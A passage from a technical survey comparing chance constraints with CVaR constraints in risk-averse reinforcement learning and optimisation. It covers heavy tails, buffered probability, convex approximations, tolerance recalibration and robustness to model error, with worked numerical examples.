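Banks measure losses in money and add them up across many positions, so the severity and coherence arguments apply to them. These arguments are weaker for a robot with a single failure state. Majumdar and Pavone, who hope that robotics will follow finance, accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. They also do not recommend CVaR on the cost of a whole run, warning that a plan can then count as too risky at the start but acceptable from every state the robot could reach next. For sequential tasks they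 prefer the nested version, which assesses risk stage by stage, though they admit its values are harder to interpret.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) constrains the CVaR of the cost of whole runs because a limit on mean cost can permit rare catastrophes. In the paper's maze, a short route earns more reward and usually costs less, but a guard occasionally appears and makes the cost far exceed the limit. A longer route has a fixed, acceptable cost. A chance constraint would allow the short route whenever the guard's probability is below ε, but a CVaR constraint can rule it out if the guard adds enough cost.

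McCarthy and colleagues also found that when the guard was rare enough, an existing CVaR-based algorithm got stuck and took neither route, even though a policy that met the constraint existed. They attribute this learning failure to cautious exploration, caused by overestimating the cost of the longer route. Their own algorithm explores more optimistically and found the longer route.

### Putting a number on harm

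CVaR needs a scale on which a cost of 200 is twice as bad as a cost of 100. Changing the units is harmless if the limit d changes with them, but measuring a collision by its energy instead of its speed can change whether a policy satisfies the constraint. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this problem by assuming that all costs are measured in money.

That assumption is hardest to accept for the worst harms. Suppose a fatal accident has cost V and nothing else has any cost. With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the constraint allows fatal accidents in at most 0.5/V of runs, so by choosing V the designer also chooses an acceptable rate of fatal accidents. That rate is one in 10,000 runs if V is 5,000, and one in 100,000 if V is 50,000.

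The usual answer is to choose the cost function carefully. Repair bills are a natural scale for damage to equipment, and engineers can ask how many minor collisions would be as bad as one serious one. This is less simple than counting failures, because an auditor has to accept these judgements as well as the test results. The costs may also need to grow faster than the physical damage. A company that could survive two losses of 100 in different years might go bankrupt from a single loss of 200. Rockafellar notes that positive homogeneity has attracted criticism, and offers a broader definition of coherence without it. CVaR keeps the property, so the designer has to build any extra aversion to large losses into C.

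### Tails with no finite average

Some distributions have tails so heavy that their mean is infinite. Suppose a policy's cost C satisfies P(C > x) = 1/x for every x above 1. At ε = 0.05, its VaR is 20, so the policy meets a chance constraint with d = 20. Its CVaR is infinite, so it fails every CVaR constraint. Assigning infinite cost to a single outcome, such as losing a spacecraft, has the same effect. Every policy with any chance of losing the spacecraft then has infinite CVaR, whether that chance is 1% or 50%, and the constraint rejects them all.

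Theorists usually assume the problem away. Rockafellar considers only costs with finite variance, and Chow and colleagues assume that both the cost of a step and the length of a run are bounded, which puts a ceiling on C. A designer can do the same by replacing C with the smaller of C and some cap M. For the heavy-tailed policy above, CVaR then becomes

20 + 20 ln(M/20).

This is about 98 for a cap of 1,000 and about 236 for a cap of one million. With a limit of d = 100, the policy passes under the lower cap and fails under the higher one, so the cap needs as much justification as the limit. A cap also removes any penalty for making a failure worse once its cost has reached M, which is harmless only if M marks total destruction.

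### Overshoot that does no harm

Policy D fails the CVaR constraint even though its cost exceeds the limit of 10 in only 4% of runs, and by only 0.7. If costs below 10 do no harm, the designer can ignore them by limiting the CVaR of the excess, (C − 10)₊, to at most 1, for example. For policy D, this CVaR is 0.04 × 0.7 / 0.05 = 0.56, so it passes. The CVaR is 1.6 for policy A, which costs 12 in 4% of runs, and 72 for policy B, so both fail.

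After this change, the constraint no longer implies the original chance constraint. A policy with a cost of 10.5 in every run has an excess of 0.5 and satisfies the new constraint, although all its runs exceed 10. The new constraint guarantees only that at most 5% of runs exceed 11. A designer who needs the original guarantee can keep CVaR on C itself and accept that this will rule out some policies like D.

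Replacing a probability limit with a CVaR constraint can raise the cost of the best solution, by an amount that depends on how heavy-tailed the uncertainty is. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, study this in problems such as deciding how much electricity capacity to build. As the tolerance shrinks to 0, using CVaR adds a negligible fraction to the cost if the uncertainty is light-tailed, but multiplies the cost by a constant factor if it is heavy-tailed. That factor grows as the tails get heavier.

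## The case for enforcing a probability limit through CVaR

A designer who has to meet a failure rate can still optimise under a CVaR constraint. The requirement remains P(C > d) ≤ ε, but the algorithm enforces CVaR ≤ d with the same d and ε. Every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also meets the requirement, though enforcing it usually lowers performance somewhat.

In operations research, the usual reason for replacing a chance constraint with a CVaR constraint is computational. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, describe two difficulties with chance constraints. Calculating the violation probability of even one candidate decision can be intractable. The acceptable decisions also tend to form a non-convex set, so a weighted average of two acceptable decisions may be unacceptable. The general problem is strongly NP-hard, and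 unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best one. In problems such as portfolio choice, a CVaR constraint makes the set of acceptable decisions convex.

That advantage does not carry over to policies, for which the better reason is that a CVaR constraint also limits severity. For any x at or above d, the worst ε share of runs includes every run that costs more than x. If costs are never negative, it follows that

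P(C > x) ≤ εd/x for every x ≥ d.

The chance constraint alone guarantees only P(C > x) ≤ ε, however large x is.

### Replacing a step with a ramp

The violation probability is the expected value of a step function, 1{C > d}, which is 1 if the cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise. For any t > 0, a ramp lies on or above this step:

1{C > d} ≤ (1 + (C − d)/t)₊.

The ramp is 0 for costs up to d − t, reaches 1 at d and keeps rising. CVaR follows in four steps.

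1. Taking expectations gives P(C > d) ≤ E[(C − d + t)₊]/t.
2. The chance constraint therefore holds if E[(C − d + t)₊] ≤ εt.
3. Writing ν = d − t and dividing by ε turns this condition into ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/ε ≤ d.
4. The designer may pick the most favourable t, so the condition only has to hold for one ν. The minimum of the left-hand side over ν is CVaR, so the condition becomes CVaR ≤ d.

The requirement t > 0 allows only cut-offs below d. Allowing cut-offs of d or more would not affect safety, because the condition can hold for them only if C never exceeds d.

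Policy A costs 0 in 96% of runs and 12 in the other 4%, so with d = 10 its true violation probability is 4%. The bound on that probability is 8% at t = 2, 4.8% at t = 10 and 52.4% at t = 20. The smallest bound over all t is 4.8%, so A passes at ε = 0.05. This bound is above 4% because, at t = 10, the ramp counts each run that costs 12 as 1.2 violations. With a larger t, it would also count some runs below the limit as partial violations.

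### Buffered probability

The smallest value of this bound is called the buffered probability of exceedance. *Buffered probability of exceedance* defines it as the probability of a tail whose average equals the threshold. For policy A, the worst 4.8% of runs have an average cost of 10, since 4% cost 12 and 0.8% cost 0.

Buffered probability is the inverse of CVaR. CVaR is the average cost of a given share of the worst runs, and buffered probability is the share whose average cost equals a given threshold. The buffered probability at threshold d is therefore at most ε exactly when the CVaR of the worst share ε is at most d. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) uses this relationship for pension saving over several periods. A saver can name a disastrous level of final wealth, and the method minimises the buffered probability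 for that level without requiring a choice of ε.

Buffered probability is useful to a designer because it expresses the CVaR constraint as a probability, as the requirement does. Policy D has a cost of 9.5 in 96% of runs and 10.7 in 4%, and policy B has a cost of 0 in 96% and 100 in 4%. Both have a true violation probability of 4%, like policy A, but their buffered probabilities are 9.6% and 40%, which are about twice and eight times a 5% limit. B still fails in only 4% of runs, because a buffered probability is not a failure frequency.

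The gap between the two probabilities matters less for averages of many independent quantities. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, both probabilities shrink at the same exponential rate as the number of quantities grows. This result helps little with policies, because the costs of successive steps in a run are rarely independent.

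### What "tightest convex approximation" means

Papers often justify using CVaR by calling it the tightest convex approximation of a chance constraint. The result behind this claim, from *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006), is narrower than the phrase suggests.

They consider every function ψ that is non-negative, non-decreasing and convex, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for z > 0. Each such function gives a bound

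P(C > d) ≤ E[ψ((C − d)/t)].

A convex function never falls below its tangent lines. If ψ has slope a just to the right of 0, then ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, and since ψ is also non-negative, ψ(z) ≥ (1 + az)₊. This is the ramp except for the factor a, which a different choice of t absorbs. (If a = 0, ψ is at least 1 everywhere and the bound is useless.) So no function in the class gives a tighter bound than the ramp, whatever the distribution of C.

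Other functions in the class can be easier to use. Nemirovski and Shapiro prefer the exponential, ψ(z) = eᶻ, which gives the Bernstein approximation. It is looser than CVaR, but easy to compute when the overrun is a weighted sum of independent random variables, where the ramp's expectation can be hard to calculate. Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025), in *Event Constrained Programming*, also list the squared ramp. It is related to the Cantelli bound, which needs only the mean and variance of the cost. They describe CVaR as the least conservative of these convex options, but say that all of them are typically quite conservative in practice.

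The theorem compares only bounds that apply a single convex function to the overrun C − d, so it does not show that the CVaR constraint gives the largest convex set of safe decisions. For example, if the overrun is linear in normally distributed quantities, the chance constraint itself gives a convex set for tolerances up to one half, and the CVaR set is generally smaller.

The result also does not extend to several limits that must hold together, such as limits on both battery wear and motor temperature in 95% of runs. Nemirovski and Shapiro find no best function for this case. A designer can apply CVaR to the largest overrun, but then has to decide how many degrees are equivalent to one unit of wear. The alternative is to split the 5% tolerance between the limits, for instance 2.5% each. Optimising the split would make the problem non-convex, so Nemirovski and Shapiro suggest equal shares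 as the simplest choice.

Policy optimisation loses convexity anyway, so a convex bound matters less. Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, replace the ramp with an S-shaped curve that levels off above the limit. Their constraint also implies the chance constraint, and it becomes exact as the curve approaches a step. Steeper curves make the problem harder to solve numerically, so Cao and Zavala start from the CVaR solution and steepen the curve in stages. But because the curve levels off, a huge overrun counts little more than a large one, and most of CVaR's control over severity is lost.

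### How much of the tolerance goes unused

If a policy's CVaR equals the limit d, then d is the mean of the worst ε share of costs. Only runs with costs above d violate the limit, and their number depends on the shape of the tail.

- If the tail is uniform, half of the worst runs lie above their mean, so the violation probability is ε/2.
- If it is exponential, the excess over VaR has some mean μ, and CVaR is VaR + μ. The probability that an exponential variable exceeds its own mean is 1/e, so the violation probability is ε/e.
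- If it is a Pareto tail, P(C > x) is proportional to x⁻ᵃ, where a lower index a means a heavier tail. For a > 1, CVaR is a/(a − 1) times VaR, so the violation probability is ε((a − 1)/a)ᵃ.

Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derive the formulas used for the exponential and Pareto cases in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. The table gives the results for ε = 5%, together with the larger CVaR tolerance at which the true violation probability would be 5%.

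| Tail | Violation probability when CVaR = d | With ε = 5% | CVaR tolerance that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ε/2 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Normal | varies with ε | 2.0% | 12.6% |
| Exponential | ε/e | 1.8% | 13.6% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 0.30ε | 1.5% | 16.9% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | ε/4 | 1.25% | 20% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.19ε | 1.0% | 26% |

The last column assumes that the whole of the larger tail has the same shape. With other shapes, the violation probability can be anywhere from 0 to just below ε. It is 0 if a policy costs exactly 10 in every run. A policy that costs either 0 or 10.01 can exceed the limit in 4.995% of runs before its CVaR passes 10.

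The share of the tolerance that a CVaR constraint leaves unused is a poor guide to how much performance it loses. Suppose a power company must build enough capacity to meet demand, and demand is exponential with a mean of 1. At tolerance ε, the chance constraint requires a capacity of ln(1/ε) and the CVaR constraint requires ln(1/ε) + 1. The CVaR capacity is 33% larger at a tolerance of 5%, 14% larger at 0.1% and 7% larger at one in a million, although its violation probability is ε/e at every tolerance. With Pareto demand of index 2, the CVaR constraint requires twice as much capacity as the chance constraint at every tolerance.

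### Recalibrating the tolerance

If constraining CVaR at 5% produces violations in only 1.8% of runs, an obvious remedy is to use a larger tolerance ε′. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (2022) studies the multiplier c for which CVaR at tolerance cε equals VaR at tolerance ε. The multiplier is called PELVE, short for "probability equivalent level of VaR and ES", where ES is expected shortfall. It is 2 for a uniform tail, e for an exponential one and 4 for a Pareto tail of index 2. It is finite only if VaR is at least the mean. Policy B has a VaR of 0 and a mean of 4, so its CVaR stays above that VaR even at a tolerance of 100%.

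Assuming too heavy a tail is dangerous here because it leads to too large a CVaR tolerance, although a heavier tail is usually the cautious assumption. *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* (2025) considers an insurer whose regulator replaces VaR at one tolerance with expected shortfall at c times that tolerance. If c is larger than the insurer's own PELVE, the insurer's required reserves fall. Similarly, a designer who assumes a Pareto tail of index 2 would raise the CVaR tolerance from 5% to 20%. If the tail were actually uniform, 10% of runs could exceed the limit.

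The designer therefore has to test the result. In Nemirovski and Shapiro's procedure, the designer solves the problem at a tolerance ε′ larger than ε, simulates the solution on a new sample and counts the violations. The count gives an upper confidence bound, which is the highest violation rate at which so few violations would still be reasonably likely. For example, 30 violations in 1,000 runs (3%) give a 95% upper bound of about 4%. If the bound is below ε, the designer can try a larger ε′, and if it is above ε, the designer reduces ε′.

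They tested this on a portfolio of 65 assets, using the Bernstein approximation rather than CVaR to maximise the profit that the investor would reach with 95% probability. At the nominal tolerance of 5%, the solution fell short of its promised profit in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations. Raising the tolerance to 30% increased this to 4.3%, with an upper bound of 5.0% on the true probability at 99.9% confidence. The promised profit rose from 5.86% to 6.89%, against a ceiling of 7.99% for any portfolio, so tuning closed about half of the gap to that ceiling. CVaR is a tighter approximation than Bernstein, so it should leave less profit for tuning to recover.

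The test needs fresh runs of the finished policy. Violation rates measured during training come partly from earlier versions of the policy, and the algorithm may have overfitted the final version to its training runs. Testing several values of ε′ and keeping the best one that passes also raises the chance of passing by luck, so each test then needs a higher confidence level.

### When the policy changes the tail

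A multiplier fits the tail of one policy, but the optimiser may select a different policy once the tolerance changes. Suppose the policy found at ε = 5% has an exponential tail, and the designer raises the tolerance to 13.6%, expecting 5% of runs to exceed the limit. A policy whose cost is 0 in 87% of runs and 10.4 in the other 13% now satisfies the constraint, because its CVaR is 9.95. If exceeding the limit increases reward, the optimiser may well select this policy, and the violation probability is then 13%. A CVaR constraint at tolerance ε′ guarantees only that the violation probability is at most ε′.

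A test on fresh runs would reveal this, but it might not lead to a good policy. As ε′ falls, the optimiser can switch abruptly from one kind of policy to another, so there may be no ε′ that gives a violation probability close to 5%. Cao and Zavala similarly say that tuning in general may reduce the conservatism of CVaR but does not eliminate it.

Recalibration is safer when decisions change the mean and spread of the cost distribution but not its shape. Norton and colleagues study portfolios whose losses come from a single family of distributions, such as the normal, Laplace or Student-t. For a fixed loss threshold, they find that the same portfolio has the lowest buffered probability whichever of these families is assumed. That portfolio also has the lowest true probability of exceeding the threshold, because within one family both probabilities depend only on how many standard deviations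 separate the mean from the threshold. A policy can also change the shape, for example by accepting a small chance of a crash to reduce wear in ordinary runs.

### Recovering the lost performance

Deo and Murthy give a formula for the factor by which CVaR raises the cost when tails are heavy. As the tolerance shrinks to 0, it tends to

(1 − 1/γ)⁻ʳ,

where γ is the tail index of the uncertain quantities and r describes how fast the required decisions grow with them. If capacity has to grow in proportion to demand, r = 1, and a tail index of 2 doubles the cost, as in the power company example.

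They also prove that the CVaR solution becomes proportional to the optimal one. If CVaR prescribes twice the optimal capacity at one site, it does so at every site. One can therefore solve the CVaR problem once and scale the whole solution down until the violation probability reaches ε, which gives an asymptotically optimal solution. Splitting the tolerance among several constraints lacks this property when tails are heavy, because it can get the proportions between sites wrong.

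In a distribution-network example at reliability levels between 80% and 95%, this search reduced the excess cost by 5 to 15 percentage points for light-tailed demand and by 50 to 120 for heavy-tailed demand. The search adds little computation because it is one-dimensional. But each step requires the violation probability, and N samples can't establish values below about 1/N without further assumptions. The theorem also requires that any scaled version of a decision is itself a possible decision. Capacities meet this condition, but there is no obvious way to scale a policy. The idea of searching along one adjustable setting, such as a safety margin, and testing the violation probability at each value might carry over.

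*Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses a different property. It assumes a finite list of scenarios with known probabilities. Multiplying the overrun C − d in each scenario by its own positive number does not change which scenarios are violations, so the chance constraint stays the same. The CVaR constraint does change, and well-chosen multipliers can make it less conservative.

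Policy D illustrates the effect. Its overrun is −0.5 in 96% of runs and 0.7 in the other 4%, and the CVaR of this overrun at ε = 0.05 is 0.46, so D fails. Multiplying the overrun in the safe runs by k changes the CVaR to

(0.04 × 0.7 − 0.01 × 0.5k)/0.05 = 0.56 − 0.1k,

so D passes once k reaches 5.6. The same method also admits policy B, whose failures cost 100, once k reaches 36. Scaling recovers the performance that CVaR sacrifices by removing its sensitivity to severity, so it suits a designer who wanted only the failure rate and used CVaR for convenience.

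Jiang and Chen prove that some choice of multipliers recovers the exact optimum if the optimal decision stays strictly below the limit with probability above 1 − ε. Policies B and D meet this condition because 96% of their runs are strictly below the limit. If exactly 5% of runs violated the limit, the worst 5% would contain no safe run to scale up, and the method would fail. For convex problems, a weaker condition is enough.

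Finding the best multipliers is NP-hard, so Jiang and Chen use heuristics that alternate between updating the multipliers and solving the resulting CVaR problem. They compare the results with ALSO-X#, an existing method that uses bisection to improve on CVaR.

| Test problems | Improvement over CVaR, scaling | Improvement over CVaR, ALSO-X# | Time, scaling | Time, ALSO-X# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several constraints, 3,000 scenarios | 1.41% | 1.34% | 525–691 s | 84–108 s |
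| Portfolios, 500 or 1,000 scenarios | 5.25% | 4.33% | 10–22 s | 0.4–1.3 s |

For the portfolios, the average improvement from scaling rose from 2.4% at a tolerance of about 5% to 9.0% at about 30%. Safety applications usually need small tolerances, where the improvement was smallest. The heuristics also solve a convex problem at every step, which would not be possible with a neural-network policy.

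### From a probability limit to a CVaR limit

A designer may instead have a policy with a certified failure rate and need to know whether it meets an owner's limit on CVaR. Checking this requires an upper bound M on the cost of any run.

If P(C > d) ≤ δ, setting ν = d in the CVaR formula gives

CVaR ≤ d + E[(C − d)₊]/ε ≤ d + (M − d)δ/ε,

because no run can exceed d by more than M − d. For δ ≤ ε, a policy that costs M in a share δ of runs and d in the rest has exactly this CVaR, so no better bound is possible from the same information.

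With d = 10, M = 1,000 and δ = ε = 5%, the bound is 1,000, which is no tighter than the ceiling M. To ensure a CVaR of at most 20, the designer would have to reduce δ to about 0.05%, a hundredth of its original value. If each step can add up to 1 to the total cost, M equals the number of steps, so the required δ is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the run.

Probability limits at several cost levels give a better bound. The average excess over a cut-off is the area under the curve of violation probabilities beyond it:

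E[(C − ν)₊] = ∫ P(C > x) dx, from x = ν upwards.

If P(C > x) ≤ q(x) at every level x, then CVaR is at most ν plus 1/ε times the area under q beyond ν. This bound holds for any ν and is tightest at the point where q falls to ε.

Take the limits P(C > 10) ≤ 5%, P(C > 50) ≤ 1% and P(C > 200) ≤ 0.1%, with a ceiling of 1,000. At ν = 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound is

10 + (40 × 0.05 + 150 × 0.01 + 800 × 0.001)/0.05 = 96.

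If the cost C has no upper bound, limits on P(C > x) bound CVaR only if they shrink fast enough as x grows. For example, if P(C > x) ≤ e^(−x/μ) for every x, CVaR is at most μ(ln(1/ε) + 1). Knowing that P(C > x) ≤ 1/x is not enough, because the area under the curve 1/x is infinite.

The conversion is exact in both directions if the cost is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. CVaR is then the probability of failure divided by ε, as in the safe-set case, but never more than 1. To limit failures to 5% of runs, a designer can run a CVaR algorithm with a tolerance of 10% and a CVaR limit of 0.5, which still allows every policy that fails in up to 5% of runs. Any chance constraint fits this form if the designer records a 1 whenever the original cost exceeds d and a 0 otherwise.

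The exact conversion loses the sensitivity to the size of a failure that made CVaR attractive for policies, because a failure that costs 100 now counts the same as one that costs 12. It can also stall learning. At a tolerance of 10%, the CVaR of the 0/1 cost is 1 whenever more than 10% of runs fail, so reducing failures from 40% to 30% leaves it unchanged. A limit of 0.05 on the mean of the same cost enforces the same requirement, and the mean falls whenever the failure rate does.

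## What each constraint promises when the model is wrong

A designer usually calculates violation probabilities and CVaRs with a model, such as a simulator or a set of estimated transition probabilities, that differs from the real system. Optimisation makes the resulting errors worse, because it favours policies whose risk the model underestimates. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that researchers in several fields have discovered this effect and given it different names, such as "the optimizer's curse".

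### CVaR as a worst-case mean

CVaR has some protection against model error built in. Give each run a weight w between 0 and 1/ε, with an average weight of 1, and multiply its probability by w. Then

CVaR = max over w of E[wC].

In its dual form, CVaR is the largest mean cost that can result from reweighting the runs so that none becomes more than 1/ε times as likely. Policy A has a cost of 0 in 96% of runs and 12 in the other 4%. At ε = 0.05, the worst reweighting makes the runs with cost 12 20 times as likely. This raises their share to 80% and the mean cost to 0.8 × 12 = 9.6.

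If a policy meets the CVaR constraint in the model, its mean cost stays within d in any real system that makes no run more than 1/ε times as likely as the model does. This guarantee covers only the mean, and the real CVaR may be well above d.

In a decision process, the model's errors are in the transition probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) multiplies each transition probability by a factor, so the probability of a run is multiplied by the product of the factors along it. The paper proves that CVaR equals the worst mean cost over all perturbations for which this product never exceeds 1/ε. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/ε a "perturbation budget". At ε = 0.05 the budget is 20, which allows errors of 1% per step for about 300 steps, or 10% per step for 31 steps.

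The equality holds only if the perturbation at each step can depend on the whole run so far. Real errors are often simpler. A wrong friction coefficient, for example, distorts the same transitions in the same way on every visit. For such errors, CVaR is still an upper bound on the mean cost, but may be pessimistic. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that a popular planning method based on the dual form can return suboptimal policies, but the dual form remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy.

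*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* also tested policies on maps in which the obstacles had moved. A policy that minimised mean cost failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, and one that minimised CVaR failed in 5. The theorem does not explain this encouraging result. If an obstacle moves into a previously free cell, a path through that cell ends in a crash, and reweighting the original runs cannot produce that crash. A more likely explanation is that the CVaR policy kept further away from obstacles.

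### Known failures and unforeseen failures

Suppose that no event is more than κ times as likely in reality as in the model. The real violation probability is then at most κ times the modelled one. For CVaR, take any reweighting of the real runs by factors up to 1/ε. Relative to the model, it changes probabilities by factors up to κ/ε, so

real CVaR at tolerance ε ≤ modelled CVaR at tolerance ε/κ.

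For both constraints, the designer can therefore guarantee a tolerance of 5% in reality when κ = 2 by imposing 2.5% in the model. If the designer leaves the tolerance at ε, the real system still meets the constraint with the same d but a tolerance of κε. Once κ reaches 1/ε, the CVaR constraint limits only the mean, and the chance constraint no longer excludes anything.

If a designer enforces a probability limit through CVaR, any unused part of the allowed violation probability serves as a margin against model error. With an exponential tail, violations can be up to 2.7 times as likely in the real system as in the model before the requirement fails, but other tail shapes may leave almost no margin.

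The factor κ can't describe failures that the model rules out, because any multiple of zero is zero. Total variation can. It is the largest difference η between the real and the modelled probability of any event. The violation probability then grows by at most η, whatever the new failures cost. CVaR needs a ceiling M on the cost of a run. At any cut-off ν, the excess (C − ν)₊ lies between 0 and M − ν, so moving a share η of the probability raises its mean by at most η(M − ν). Setting ν to the modelled VaR gives

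real CVaR ≤ modelled CVaR + (M − VaR)η/ε.

The table applies these rules to policy A, with d = 10, ε = 0.05 and M = 1,000. Each entry is the worst value that the error allows.

| Model error | Violation probability (limit 5%) | CVaR (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 9.6 |
| Events up to 1.25 times as likely | 5% | 12 |
| Events up to twice as likely | 8% | 12 |
| Total variation of 0.5% | 4.5% | 109.6 |
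| Total variation of 1% | 5% | 209.6 |

If the model is wrong only about how often known failures happen, CVaR cannot exceed 12, because no run in the model has a higher cost. An unforeseen failure in 0.5% of runs can raise CVaR more than elevenfold. To keep it within 10, the designer would have to know that the total variation distance between the model and reality is at most 0.002%.

A rough model can therefore be good enough to certify a failure rate but far too rough to certify a CVaR. This isn't really a defect of CVaR, since the violation probability stays near 4% only because it ignores how severe the violations are. Both are harder to certify over long runs, because model errors accumulate. If each step's transition probabilities are off by up to 0.01% in total variation, the distribution of 100-step runs can be off by about 1%.

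### When only the mean and variance are known

A designer can require the constraint to hold for every distribution in a chosen set, called an ambiguity set, instead of correcting for model error afterwards. This is known as distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

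Suppose the designer knows only the mean μ and variance σ² of C. For μ < d, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε leads to the Cantelli constraint,

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

The condition μ ≤ d is needed because a mean far above the limit would also make the square large. Taking square roots gives the equivalent form μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d. At ε = 0.05, the limit must be at least 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. Tangri and Calliess, who base a trust-region algorithm on this constraint, point out that no bound using only the mean and variance can be tighter.

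The dual form leads to the same expression for CVaR. For any permitted weights,

E[wC] − μ = E[(w − 1)(C − μ)],

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most σ times the standard deviation of w. Since w averages 1 and never exceeds 1/ε, its variance is at most 1/ε − 1. CVaR is therefore at most μ + σ√(1/ε − 1).

A two-valued distribution attains this bound by putting probability ε on the bound itself and the rest on a single lower cost. The worst runs then all have the same cost, so their average equals the lowest cost among them. With slightly more than ε on the upper value, VaR comes arbitrarily close to the bound. The worst-case chance constraint and the worst-case CVaR constraint are therefore the same.

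El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003), in *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization*, studied worst-case VaR for investment portfolios. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information*, proved that the worst-case chance constraint and the worst-case CVaR constraint are equivalent for several uncertain quantities with known means and covariances, provided that the loss is concave or quadratic in those quantities.

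The worst case at ε = 0.05 is as follows for policies A, B (0 in 96% of runs, 100 in 4%) and D (9.5 in 96%, 10.7 in 4%).

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR | Worst case for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 2.35 | 0 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| B | 4 | 19.6 | 0 | 80 | 89.4 |
| D | 9.55 | 0.24 | 9.5 | 10.46 | 10.57 |

With d = 10, all three policies fail the Cantelli constraint, even though A meets both of the original constraints. Every policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint, but some policies meet only the CVaR constraint.

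For these policies, replacing VaR with CVaR accounts for most of the added conservatism, and ignoring the shape of the distribution adds little. Despite the name "distribution-free", the guarantee holds only if the mean and variance are right for the real system. If an unforeseen failure costs 1,000 in 0.5% of policy A's runs, the variance rises from 5.5 to nearly 5,000, and a guarantee based on the old variance no longer holds.

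The equivalence always holds when the known mean and variance are those of C. It can fail when they are those of a disturbance, such as wind, and the cost is a convex function of that disturbance. Zymler and colleagues give an example with a disturbance z of mean 0 and variance 1, an overrun equal to the larger of z − 1 and 4z − 4, and ε = 0.5. The overrun is positive only if z exceeds 1, which Cantelli's inequality limits to half of all cases, so the worst-case chance constraint holds. But z could be −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The overrun is then 4 in an eighth of cases and at most −1 in the rest, so the CVaR is 0.25. Because this is positive, the CVaR constraint fails.

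### Distributions close to the data

Distributions with the same mean and variance can look very different. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance always includes some implausible ones that plenty of data would rule out. Many researchers therefore use a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a distance θ of the observed one. The distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the probability moved times how far it moves. For instance, moving 1% of runs from a cost of 0 to a cost of 10 gives a distance of 0.1. The designer can shrink θ as data accumulate.

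The two constraints also differ in how much model error they tolerate. In *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) describe both in terms of the total movement needed to make a share ε of the samples unsafe. Under the chance constraint, samples that are already unsafe need no movement. The CVaR constraint also subtracts their overruns from the total. Under policy A, 4% of runs are already unsafe, and pushing a further 1% from 0 to the limit takes 0.1, so the chance constraint tolerates any θ up to 0.1. The CVaR constraint subtracts 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 for the existing overruns of 2, so it tolerates θ only up to 0.02.

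For the cost of a fixed policy, the two conditions are

- chance constraint: CVaR of min(C, d) + θ/ε ≤ d
- CVaR constraint: CVaR of C + θ/ε ≤ d.

A chance constraint that must hold for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball is therefore a CVaR constraint on the cost capped at d. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2021) uses the general form of this result, which replaces the capped cost with the distance to the unsafe set.

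| Policy | Largest θ under the chance constraint | Largest θ under the CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | fails even at θ = 0 |
| D | 0.005 | fails even at θ = 0 |

The ordinary chance constraint treats all three policies alike, but the robust version is much stricter about D. D's ordinary runs have a cost of 9.5, so a small error in the model could push many of them over the limit. The usual complaint that CVaR penalises acceptable costs just below d is somewhat weaker when the model is uncertain, because a robust chance constraint penalises them too. The robust constraint still doesn't account for the size of overruns, so A and B get the same score.

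Unlike the total-variation bound, neither condition requires costs to have an upper limit. A Wasserstein ball allows unforeseen failures, but the higher their cost, the rarer they must be. This assumption is reasonable if the model makes many small errors, but less so if it might have missed a high-cost failure altogether.

Optimising under the exact chance constraint over a Wasserstein ball requires solving mixed-integer programs, which quickly become too slow as problems grow. The CVaR version is convex when the loss is linear and the decision doesn't affect the distribution, but Chen and colleagues show that its solutions can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

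### Robust constraints in control and decision processes

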